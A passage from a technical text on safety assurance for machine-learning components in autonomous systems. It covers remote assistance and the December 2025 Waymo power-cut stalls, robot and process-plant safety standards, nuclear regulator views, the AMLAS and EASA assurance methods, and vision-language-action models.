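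Regulators therefore want a fallback in case nobody responds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's standard GB 44721:2026 requires a Level 3 system to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person does not take over, and to be able to change lanes as part of it. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A manufacturer that meets this requirement has already built much of what a Level 4 system needs.

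### Remote assistance

The shuttle has no driver's seat, so any human help must be remote. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. For example, the shuttle may stop behind a delivery van and send an image to the control room, where an assistant confirms that the shuttle can go around the van.

Such help is too slow for emergencies. If the video arrives half a second late and the assistant takes 1.5 seconds to react, a shuttle at full speed travels 11 metres in that time, which is further than its stopping distance. The assistant may also see less than a driver would, and can give the wrong answer, as one did in Austin about a stopped school bus. The monitor should therefore check each answer just as it checks the network's own decisions, so that the shuttle doesn't hit someone because the assistant wrongly said the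 road was clear.

Capacity is a less obvious limit. Suppose one assistant looks after ten shuttles, each needs help once an hour, and each request takes a minute. The assistant is busy a sixth of the time. Then a power cut darkens the signals at the crossings, and every shuttle needs help after five minutes of driving. The assistant can still handle only one request a minute, so each shuttle gets a turn every ten minutes and spends half its time stopped in the road. Staffing based on the average load fails here because the requests have a common cause, like the failures of redundant sensors.

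### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes also ask a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing, a precaution the company introduced early in its deployment. This had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

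The Voice of San Francisco gives the fullest account of how the overload developed, based on a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. The cars coped at first, but requests built up towards the evening. Waymo did not suspend its service at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, and because the electricity company had predicted that power would return sooner than it did. Waymo eventually stopped taking passengers, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

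Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts misreported the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars had roughly one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

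The county transportation authority, SFCTA, records in its summary of the hearing that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. In January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even if the number was small, a single obstruction could lead to a patient's death.

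At the hearing, Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. It said that staffing could expand with demand and that basing some assistants in the Philippines had played no role. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, though, because the company wrote the confirmation rule into the software, and the rule was safe for one car but not for hundreds at once.

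Stanford CIS points to another problem with treating each car separately. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to move particular cars first to clear the jam, and an assistant who deals with one car at a time may not notice which. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Adding assistants does not help cars that cannot reach them. The article warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

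Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. It also says it has revised its emergency procedures and improved its staffing for major incidents. When cars request confirmation less often, fewer of them stall, but humans also check fewer of these crossings, and the company has to show that the cars do not need those checks. City departments also wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically, but Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required operators of driverless cars to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

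Many cars have stalled at once again since then, for different reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes how the company suspended service in November when its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo reports 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers have, but crash rates do not count harm to patients whose ambulances are delayed.

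The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale, and ambulances use its roads every day. Brakes that engage when the power fails make the shuttle fail-safe but also hard to move out of the way. The team could fit a manual brake release that any porter can reach, keep the shuttle's stopping places clear of the ambulance route, and limit the fleet to the number that on-site staff can push aside within a few minutes.

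## Robots and industrial plants

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop without harming anyone, whereas a stopped shuttle can block an ambulance. The arm's surroundings are also simpler, because the employer decides who may come near it and can put up a fence. Designers of robot cells and chemical plants, unlike the shuttle's operator, can therefore often keep learned components out of their safety functions. This is harder with robots that have to balance and with dangers that no simple sensor can measure.

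### Protective stops

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its application and cell. ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 2 in February 2025.

A protective stop is a stop that a safety device triggers, such as a laser scanner near the floor or a switch on a gate. An emergency stop, by contrast, needs a person to press a button. The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways of stopping:

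- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, and the brakes hold the arm.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the arm, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 slows the arm and leaves the motors on to hold it still. In a robot cell, a monitor then cuts the power if the arm moves.

Category 2 lets the robot resume quickly once the person has left.

Machine builders grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, which roughly corresponds to the safety integrity level. PL d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the previous edition often required PL d whatever the robot or application, whereas the new one sets the level for each safety function according to the risk. According to IBF Solutions, very weak robots now form a separate class, for which PL b is usually enough. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit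 Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011.

A developer who wants to use a learned component can now look for a function with a low required performance level. But performance levels, like SILs, quantify only hardware failures, not a network's recognition failures.

### Speed and separation monitoring

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot may keep moving while people are nearby, but it has to stop before anyone can touch it. The required distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot is still:

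distance = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + ½v_r·t_s + C

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_s is the stopping time, and C is an allowance for measurement errors and for an arm reaching past the sensor. The factor of ½ comes from assuming that the robot slows at a steady rate.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and the allowance is 0.3 metres. A laser scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds. A learned detector takes 0.3 seconds longer because it has to process each image and confirm the detection across several of them.

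| Part of the distance | Laser scanner | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot is still | 0.80 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowance | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.40 m | 2.18 m |

The extra 0.3 seconds more than doubles the floor area that people must stay out of, from about 6 to 15 square metres. To keep the distance at 1.4 metres with the slower detector, the robot would have to slow to 0.4 m/s. Neither the larger area nor the lower speed protects a person whom the network never detects.

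A better design uses both sensors. The learned detector covers a wide area and slows the robot to 0.4 m/s when someone approaches. The scanner alone triggers the protective stop, at a distance that depends on the robot's measured speed (1.4 metres at full speed, 0.8 metres at 0.4 m/s). If the detector misses someone, the robot stays at full speed and the scanner triggers the stop when the person is 1.4 metres away. As in the Simplex architecture, the learned component affects performance, but stopping in time does not depend on it.

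A network that can cancel a scanner's stops is part of the safety function. A scanner stops the robot for pallets as well as people, so designers may want to use a network that recognises pallets to cancel the unnecessary stops. If the network mistook a person for a pallet, that person would have no protection.

### Robots that have to balance

Cutting a robot's power stops it safely only if it stays in place without power. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine, whereas a humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright and falls over if a category 0 stop cuts its power. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

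The separation distance would also be too short. In the scanner example, the person may be only 0.3 metres away when the robot stops, easily close enough for it to fall on them. Adding the robot's height increases the separation distance to about 3.1 metres, which would rule out most work alongside people.

The robot could instead stop walking and keep balancing, or kneel down before its power goes off. Both responses need working motors, sensors, computers and a battery, so the stop function has to be fail-operational. Kneeling also takes time, and a person walks 3.2 metres in two seconds. Many humanoids balance using a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so their protective stop depends on a learned component.

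A proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, would set safety requirements for robots with "actively controlled stability", ISO's term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the proposal notes that companies already use such robots, although no ISO safety standard covered them. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, so its requirements could still change.

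The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it probably would not apply to a humanoid that carries linen through a hospital ward, or to one in a home. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots into particular applications. According to The Robot Report, IEEE's study group wants standards to add measures of stability, test methods and rules for how a robot behaves as it falls. Without an agreed measure of stability, a manufacturer has no standard way to show that its robot is less likely to fall on someone than a competitor's.

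### Learned safety functions under the EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, robot makers will also have to follow the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive. It starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the July 2026 amendments to EU AI law. The amendments did not change that date.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need third-party assessment. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of some other products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's machinery expert group, confirm that manufacturers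 of products in the six categories cannot do this.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Read literally, the term covers only systems that keep learning in service, which would exclude almost every network that engineers now consider for safety functions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term also covers models whose training ends before sale. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from the broad reading, but that reading fits the rule's purpose better because a network is still hard to assess after its training stops.

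If the hospital shuttle counted as a machine, a third party would have to assess the camera detector under the broad reading, because the detector performs part of the safety function. A conventional lidar function would not need assessment on this ground. Retraining the detector would probably require a new assessment.

At first, the assessor will have few AI-specific requirements to apply. The European Union has told the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, but the new requirements need not apply until 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. Until then, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, where these exist.

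The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety function under the AI Act, excluding AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component. A network that only chooses a robot arm's fastest route could therefore qualify, unless other equipment makes its mistakes harmless.

### Layers of protection in process plants

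Process plants separate optimisation from safety more strictly than robot makers do. In a chemical reactor that can overheat and explode, the ordinary control system keeps the temperature near its target. If it fails, an alarm alerts an operator. If the operator does not respond, a safety instrumented system shuts the process down, which engineers call a trip. If that fails too, a relief valve releases the pressure.

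The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, valves, and computer or relays. Its logic can be as short as "if two of the three thermometers read above 180 °C, close the feed valve". A spring usually closes the valve if the power fails. Designers keep this equipment separate from the control system so that one fault cannot both cause overheating and keep the valve open.

Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by each layer's chance of failing. The table uses invented figures. The second row adds a learned optimiser that saves energy by running the reactor closer to its temperature limit. In the third row, the same optimiser also selects which alarms the operator sees, so when it is wrong about the reactor, the operator gets no useful warning.

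| Arrangement | Overheating | Operator fails | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million years |
| Learned optimiser | Once a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Optimiser also filters alarms | Once a year | Always | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 years |

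The risk rises a hundredfold even though the trip is unchanged. Keeping a learned component out of the safety instrumented system therefore does not show that it has no effect on safety. The team also has to check how often the component will activate the trip, and whether it creates a common-cause failure in the layers before the trip.

### Why learned components stay out of the trip

Process plants usually allow a learned component to advise operators or optimise the process, but not to be part of the trip function. This restriction has little downside where a simple measurement can reveal the danger. For example, a thermometer can show that a reactor is too hot, and a neural network would add complexity without adding information.

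Companies have let learned components control processes under this rule. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting the valves itself. The plant's operator then adopted it permanently, and the companies reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

In 2018 DeepMind described a learned system that controlled the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose settings that it predicted would save energy. The local control system checked those settings against limits the operators had set, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. Both cases show that learned control can work in production, but neither is evidence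 about a learned trip.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The fullest official advice on such uses is the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with other agencies from the US, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

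According to CISA and its partners, industrial plants mostly use predictive models close to the equipment, to detect anomalies or predict when a machine will need maintenance, and large language models in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

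The advice on other kinds of AI is less absolute. The agencies say operators should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. Operators should also know how to bypass the AI and include its failures in their safety procedures. The agencies prefer designs that send plant data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network. This prevents an attacker who takes over a maintenance model from using it to reach the valves.

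These recommendations can conflict. CISA warns that a problem with active control can escalate before operators notice it, in which case a human in the loop is too slow to help. Relying on AI can also erode the manual skills that operators need when the AI fails. Conventional automation is therefore a better fallback than manual control, provided that the plant maintains the old controller and tests switching to it.

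The boundary around the safety function is also unclear. CISA's examples of AI in local controllers include small models that help maintain "a known safe state". That is close to what a safety instrumented system does, and the guidance does not explain how an operator should justify using AI for it. According to the guidance, AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and existing AI standards mostly suit office computing.

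### The nuclear regulators

Another reason for caution at nuclear plants is that a reactor remains dangerous after a trip. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the cooling has to keep working.

In September 2024 the British, US and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. Adelard quotes a passage from it describing two opposite problems with human supervision. Staff may distrust the system and second-guess everything it does, or trust it so completely that they stop checking and are no longer an effective backup. The regulators suggest conventional software guardrails, better training, and alarms for when the AI's performance is questionable.

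The alarms are the weakest of these measures if they rely on the network's own confidence estimates. In its March 2026 study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, Adelard warns against treating such estimates as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. Conventional guardrails avoid this weakness because engineers can analyse them separately from the network.

Adelard divide uses of AI into four levels of autonomy: giving information, giving advice, taking limited control, and full autonomy. They recommend developing assurance methods for the first three before attempting the fourth. In their view, a learned component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications, so a licensee has to justify the whole system around it. They identify three arguments that a licensee could make:

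1. The plant can tolerate any output from the AI. For example, a conventional limiter keeps a flow rate within a range in which every value is safe.
2. The AI could cause a hazard, but a monitor or a person will prevent it.
3. The AI adds some risk but removes a greater one, so the total is as low as reasonably practicable.

The first argument is the easiest to check only when the AI's outputs are simple. If the AI sets ten valves, someone has to show that every combination of positions is safe, not just each position separately. Adelard also points out that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the licensee still has to show that the AI is worth having.

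The second argument often depends on an operator who has the time and knowledge to recognise a mistake that looks plausible. Adelard expect that most nuclear uses will need a human to approve key decisions, but warn that organisations may put people in this role mainly to take the blame. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation based on 500 sensor readings is not an independent layer of protection.

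British practice makes it especially hard to put AI in a trip function. Licensees justify computer-based safety systems by showing that they were developed to an excellent standard and by having independent assessors test and analyse them. Adelard considers both difficult to do for AI, because good development practice is still unsettled and assessors can do little with a trained network except test it from outside. It thinks AI is unlikely to be an option for some highly critical functions.

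### The case for relaxing the rule

Adelard's third argument is the best reason to make exceptions. A robot that sometimes drops its load may still be justified if it replaces people who would otherwise work in a radioactive area. The same reasoning could apply to a trip, because a network might detect a combination of slightly abnormal readings minutes before any single reading reached its limit, or detect a vapour cloud on camera before the cloud reached a gas sensor.

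The required reliability may also be lower than it seems. A SIL 1 function that acts less than once a year is allowed to fail on up to 1 in 10 demands. A good network could plausibly do better, but it is hard to show that it will during real accidents, which are rare and may look unlike anything in its training data. A plant that has never had a runaway reaction has no recordings of one, and simulations contain only the accidents that engineers have thought of.

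The most promising compromise is to let the learned component trigger a trip but never prevent one. If it misses a danger, the conventional trip still works. The operator gains some protection without having to show that the learned component is highly reliable, as long as nobody uses the extra protection to justify weakening the other layers.

False trips are still a drawback of this arrangement. Shutting down and restarting a plant stresses equipment and requires unusual manual work, and in a nuclear plant each trip places a demand on the cooling systems. If a network checked the plant every second and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, it would cause about 32 unnecessary trips a year. Reducing that to one every three years would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100 million. Until a network can achieve that rate, it is safer to have it alert an operator or gradually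 reduce the plant's output, and to use only the thermometers to trigger a full trip.

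## Evidence from data and training

The shuttle's camera detector performs part of the safety function, so the team has to show that it misses no more than 1 person in 1,000. An assessor could trace a requirement on conventional software to lines of code and their tests. For a learned component, the assessor has to follow a longer chain, from the hazard to a requirement on the network, then to requirements on the data, the trained network, and finally the copy that runs in the vehicle.

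### The AMLAS stages

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building this chain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each of which contributes part of a safety case.

| Stage | What the developer produces | What a reviewer checks |
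|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of its role, the whole system and the surroundings | The requirements follow from the hazard analysis, and the descriptions are complete |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the network's performance and robustness | A network within these limits would also meet the stage 1 requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a log of how people made them | The requirements are sufficient and the data meet them |
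| 4. Model learning | A trained network, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The reasons for each decision are sound |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used, and proofs where feasible | The testers were independent and the data were hard enough |
| 6. Deployment | Results on the vehicle's own hardware, and a list of assumptions to monitor | The network still meets its requirements once installed |

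Developers often have to go back to an earlier stage. If the team found during verification that the shuttle's detector failed on wheelchair users at dusk, they might add a requirement for that group, collect more images and retrain the detector.

The stage 1 requirements state what any component in that role must do, so they do not mention machine learning. They can also take account of other safeguards. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note that a redundant conventional component can reduce the demands on the learned component, as the lidar function does for the shuttle's detector.

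AMLAS assumes that the system-level requirements are right, so a team can follow every stage correctly and still miss a hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which a new hazard came to light after deployment. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and the developers had to revisit their hazard analysis. Teams have also applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. These cases show that the method can be applied in practice, but they do not measure whether it makes systems safer.

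### Turning a safety requirement into a score

Hawkins uses the same kind of example, a stop-sign detector, in his worked case for ISO/PAS 8800. He helped develop AMLAS, so the case illustrates that method but is not independent evidence for it. The detector must find signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, limit false detections, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

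Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall increases. A detection counts as correct only if the box the network draws sufficiently overlaps the true box.

A reviewer should question whether 0.90 is enough. A detector that found 90 per cent of signs and never reported a false one would have an average precision of 0.90 but miss twice as many signs as the 95 per cent requirement allows. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold, but he gives no calculation to support it. The shuttle's team would do better to set separate limits on missed people, false alarms and position errors.

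The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign damage and partial obstruction of the sign. These ranges determine much of what the data must contain.

### Relevant and accurate data

Data are relevant if they resemble what the component will meet in service. In Hawkins, the developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads, for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. The camera that took them differs from the vehicle's but has the same resolution and comparable performance. The developers remove signs that British roads do not have. The data still lack British signs that were missing from the German images, and many of the remaining signs stand on the opposite side of the road from their British equivalents.

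An Airbus speech recogniser for air traffic control performed very well on Airbus recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on public recordings from elsewhere (EASA, 2024). The recogniser was part of MLEAP, a research project for EASA on approving machine learning in aviation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project from 2022 to 2024.

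Accuracy depends mainly on the labels. In the stop-sign case, the people drawing the boxes receive training, include the whole sign even when it is partly hidden, and have random samples of their work checked. Software can help find mistakes. The MLEAP team ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it flagged 120 label errors, or 0.2 per cent. The team warned that the tool finds label errors only in classification tasks, needs a well-trained network, and cannot replace human checking.

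A labelling error rate of 0.2 per cent would be too high for the shuttle's test data, because it is twice the rate at which the detector is allowed to miss people. Labelling errors may also hide the detector's failures. If a labeller and the network both overlook a person in deep shadow, the test counts the image as correct. Having two people label each test image would help, as would checking the lidar recordings for solid objects that neither of them marked.

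### Balance and rare cases

Data are balanced if every class has enough examples. Hawkins requires equal numbers of each sign in the British regulations, but images of some wildlife warnings are scarce. The developers merge these signs into one class and leave out some of the many speed-limit signs. Merging is reasonable only if the car should respond to the merged signs in the same way, which a reviewer should check.

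Balance conflicts with representativeness. The MLEAP team calls a data set representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in service. Suppose 1 in 200 people on the shuttle's route uses a wheelchair. A representative sample of 100,000 people would include only 500 wheelchair users. Raising that to 20,000 would help the network learn, but the miss rate on that sample would differ from the miss rate on the site. The developers therefore need an enriched set for training and a representative one for estimating how often the detector will miss people.

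Completeness means covering the whole range of conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins defines four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. If 52,000 images were divided equally among 43 signs, each sign would have about 1,200, less than one image per combination. Hawkins requires only the viable combinations, but real images cluster in ordinary weather, which leaves fewer for other conditions.

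A more practical approach is to record the conditions in each image and look for the most general combinations with too few examples. MLEAP tested a method that lists them. For the shuttle, it might list "wheelchair user at night" instead of dozens of narrower combinations that also specify rain and glare. The result depends on how many examples count as enough and which conditions people record. If nobody has a category for motorised stretchers, the method cannot show that they are missing.

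Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images. In the stop-sign case, they use mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then check a sample by eye. But if the same software produces the rain for both training and verification, a network could do well in verification by learning how that software draws rain.

MLEAP's detector of aircraft damage shows how little synthetic images may help. The team had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. The detector achieved 62 per cent accuracy on dents and 41 per cent on lightning strikes, against a target of 95 per cent. The team made synthetic images by altering existing ones, but activity inside the network followed the same pattern with and without them, so the team concluded that the network had not learned from them. Only three test images showed lightning strikes. If each showed one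 strike, a detector that found only half of all strikes would still have a one-in-eight chance of finding all three.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, concludes that no single method can establish data completeness or representativeness. The project team identified more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing, and all of them needed experts to interpret the results.

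### Choosing a network and testing it on separate data

Training involves chance, so developers usually train many candidate networks and compare them on an internal test set. The best network's score then overstates its reliability. Suppose 50 detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000, their misses are unrelated, and the team tests each on 10,000 people. The detectors will miss ten people on average, but the luckiest will typically miss only three or four, and the team will select it.

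AMLAS therefore requires separate verification data. In the stop-sign case, people who had no part in development prepare this data. It doesn't have to be balanced, and they deliberately include many hard images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The failure rate on such images reveals weaknesses but does not estimate the failure rate in service.

The shuttle's team should split the data into training and verification sets by person and day, not by frame. If frames of the same nurse crossing the road are in both sets, the network may do well in verification because it was trained on images of her. If the detector fails verification and the team retrains it to correct those failures, the next verification needs new data.

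Hawkins tests the effect of fog by adding increasing haze to the images, and finds that the selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting in an image-processing model, not a visibility in metres. To use this result, the shuttle's team would have to find out which setting corresponds to the 30 metres of visibility in its operating limits, for example by photographing the same objects in real fog.

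### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's counterpart to AMLAS is learning assurance, set out in non-binding guidance. Learning assurance extends the V-shaped process for conventional software into a W. The first half of the W runs from requirements through data management and training to verification of the trained model (EASA, 2021). In the second half, engineers implement the model for the aircraft's computer, verify that version and integrate it. The process also includes an independent check of the data and the learning.

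The second verification is necessary because the version on board can behave differently. Engineers often store a network's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. The network might give a person at dusk a score of 0.51 on the developers' machine and 0.49 in the shuttle, where anything below 0.50 counts as no detection. The overall miss rate might hardly change, because rounding raises other people's scores. The team should therefore compare the two versions person by person as well as on average. AMLAS also requires developers to repeat verification on the target hardware.

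EASA divides the process into numbered objectives, which make omissions easier to notice. One requires an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, which the MLEAP team tested by removing training data and retraining. For one class of dent, accuracy stayed about the same until they had removed 75 per cent of the data. This suggests more images of the same kind would have added little. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators have not yet specified which tools and methods applicants should use to meet the objectives.

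### Bounds on generalisation

Another objective calls for "quantifiable generalisation guarantees". Generalisation is a network's ability to perform as well on new data as on its training data. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse it can do. One of the simplest holds with 95 per cent probability:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln 20)/(2n))

n is the number of independent training examples, and N is the number of networks that training could have produced. The bound includes N because it has to allow for networks that merely memorise the examples.

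If a network has 1,000 adjustable numbers, each with 256 possible values, and trains on a million images, the bound allows its true error rate to be up to 5.3 percentage points above its training error rate. With a million adjustable numbers, the margin is 167 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Even the 5.3-point margin is far too wide for a detector that may miss only 0.1 per cent of people.

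Better bounds exist, and MLEAP tested 17 of them. EASA reports that they can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. Scores on some measures tended to be better for networks that generalised worse, so developers who relied on them could choose a less safe network. One of MLEAP's examples was a collision-avoidance system for drones, which uses 45 small networks to replace tables covering about 600 million inputs. Bounds are more promising for networks of this size, but developers can also check every table entry directly.

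Testing a finished network on fresh data gives a tighter result because the same formula then has to cover only one network (N = 1). With a million independent verification examples, the margin falls to 0.12 percentage points. The result is still an average, and it applies only while conditions on the site match the data. The MLEAP team recommends adding simulation, statistical tests and analysis of individual errors.

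### End-to-end driving models

The methods above work best when a network has one defined task, such as finding people. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into steering or other driving commands. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) gives two arguments for this design: it is easier to scale, and developers can train the whole system to drive well, which avoids the errors that build up between separately trained parts.

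An end-to-end shuttle might have no separate output for detecting a person 12 metres ahead, so the team could not apply the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 to detection. They could instead require the shuttle to brake for at least 999 people in 1,000, which is closer to what matters for safety. But after a failure, they would not know whether the network had missed the person or misjudged the shuttle's path, so they would not know which data to collect. Testing is also harder because each driving command changes the next camera images, so a set of labelled images is no longer enough.

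Some designs add intermediate outputs, such as a map of nearby objects. These help only if the driving commands depend on them, because otherwise the network could mark a person correctly on its map and still not stop the vehicle.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results, not safety guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to monitor or limit the learned planner, a role the shuttle's lidar function could fill. *Testing Between the Test Cases* uses formal verification to calculate the range of steering commands a network can give as visibility worsens. That supports a requirement on steering but does not show that the network recognises people.

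### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model combines perception, language and physical action in one network, so a person can tell a robot what to do in ordinary words. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how RT-2, an influential early example, learned from web data and robot demonstrations together, treating the robot's actions like words in a sentence. Companies are now deploying these models in factories, services and farming.

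Developers cannot carry out AMLAS's data stage in full for such a model, because nobody has inspected all of the web data and it is unclear what relevance or balance would mean for text and pictures unrelated to the robot's job. They can still apply the data requirements to the robot demonstrations and the test data, but this does not show what the model learned from the web data. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS mainly concerns conventional supervised learning, not generative models.

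The company that builds a vehicle or robot often did not train the model it uses. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which considers language models in cars, therefore separates upstream assurance by the model's provider from downstream assurance by the company that installs it. It develops part of a safety argument about late steering and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models. The carmaker can measure delays itself, but it needs the provider's cooperation to learn about the training data or be warned of updates.

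*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hazard of a passenger giving a dangerous instruction, such as telling the car to reverse towards a pedestrian. It extends the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions as well as dangerous ones, and provides one argument template for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera.

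The templates make clear what a developer must show, but the evidence is harder to obtain. Yu and colleagues list nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, but passengers can phrase instructions in countless ways. They also justify accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points in the simulator. But on a real road, refusing can be dangerous, for example when a passenger asks the car to stop because someone is trapped in the door.

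Other proposals change the model's training or behaviour. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes three:

- SafeVLA assigns a cost to physically dangerous behaviour, and trains the model to do its task while keeping the total cost below a limit.
- Gemini Robotics gives the model further training on safety data, guided by written principles.
- GPI estimates the model's confidence, so that the robot can pause, ask for help or make a new plan when it is unsure.

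SafeVLA's cost limit, written principles and pausing when uncertain could all reduce accidents, but none gives a failure rate that a safety case could use. If SafeVLA's limit applies to average cost, a robot could meet it while being harmless in almost every task and very dangerous in a few. Written principles do not guarantee how a model will act in a new situation, and a robot that pauses when it is uncertain will not pause when it is confidently wrong.

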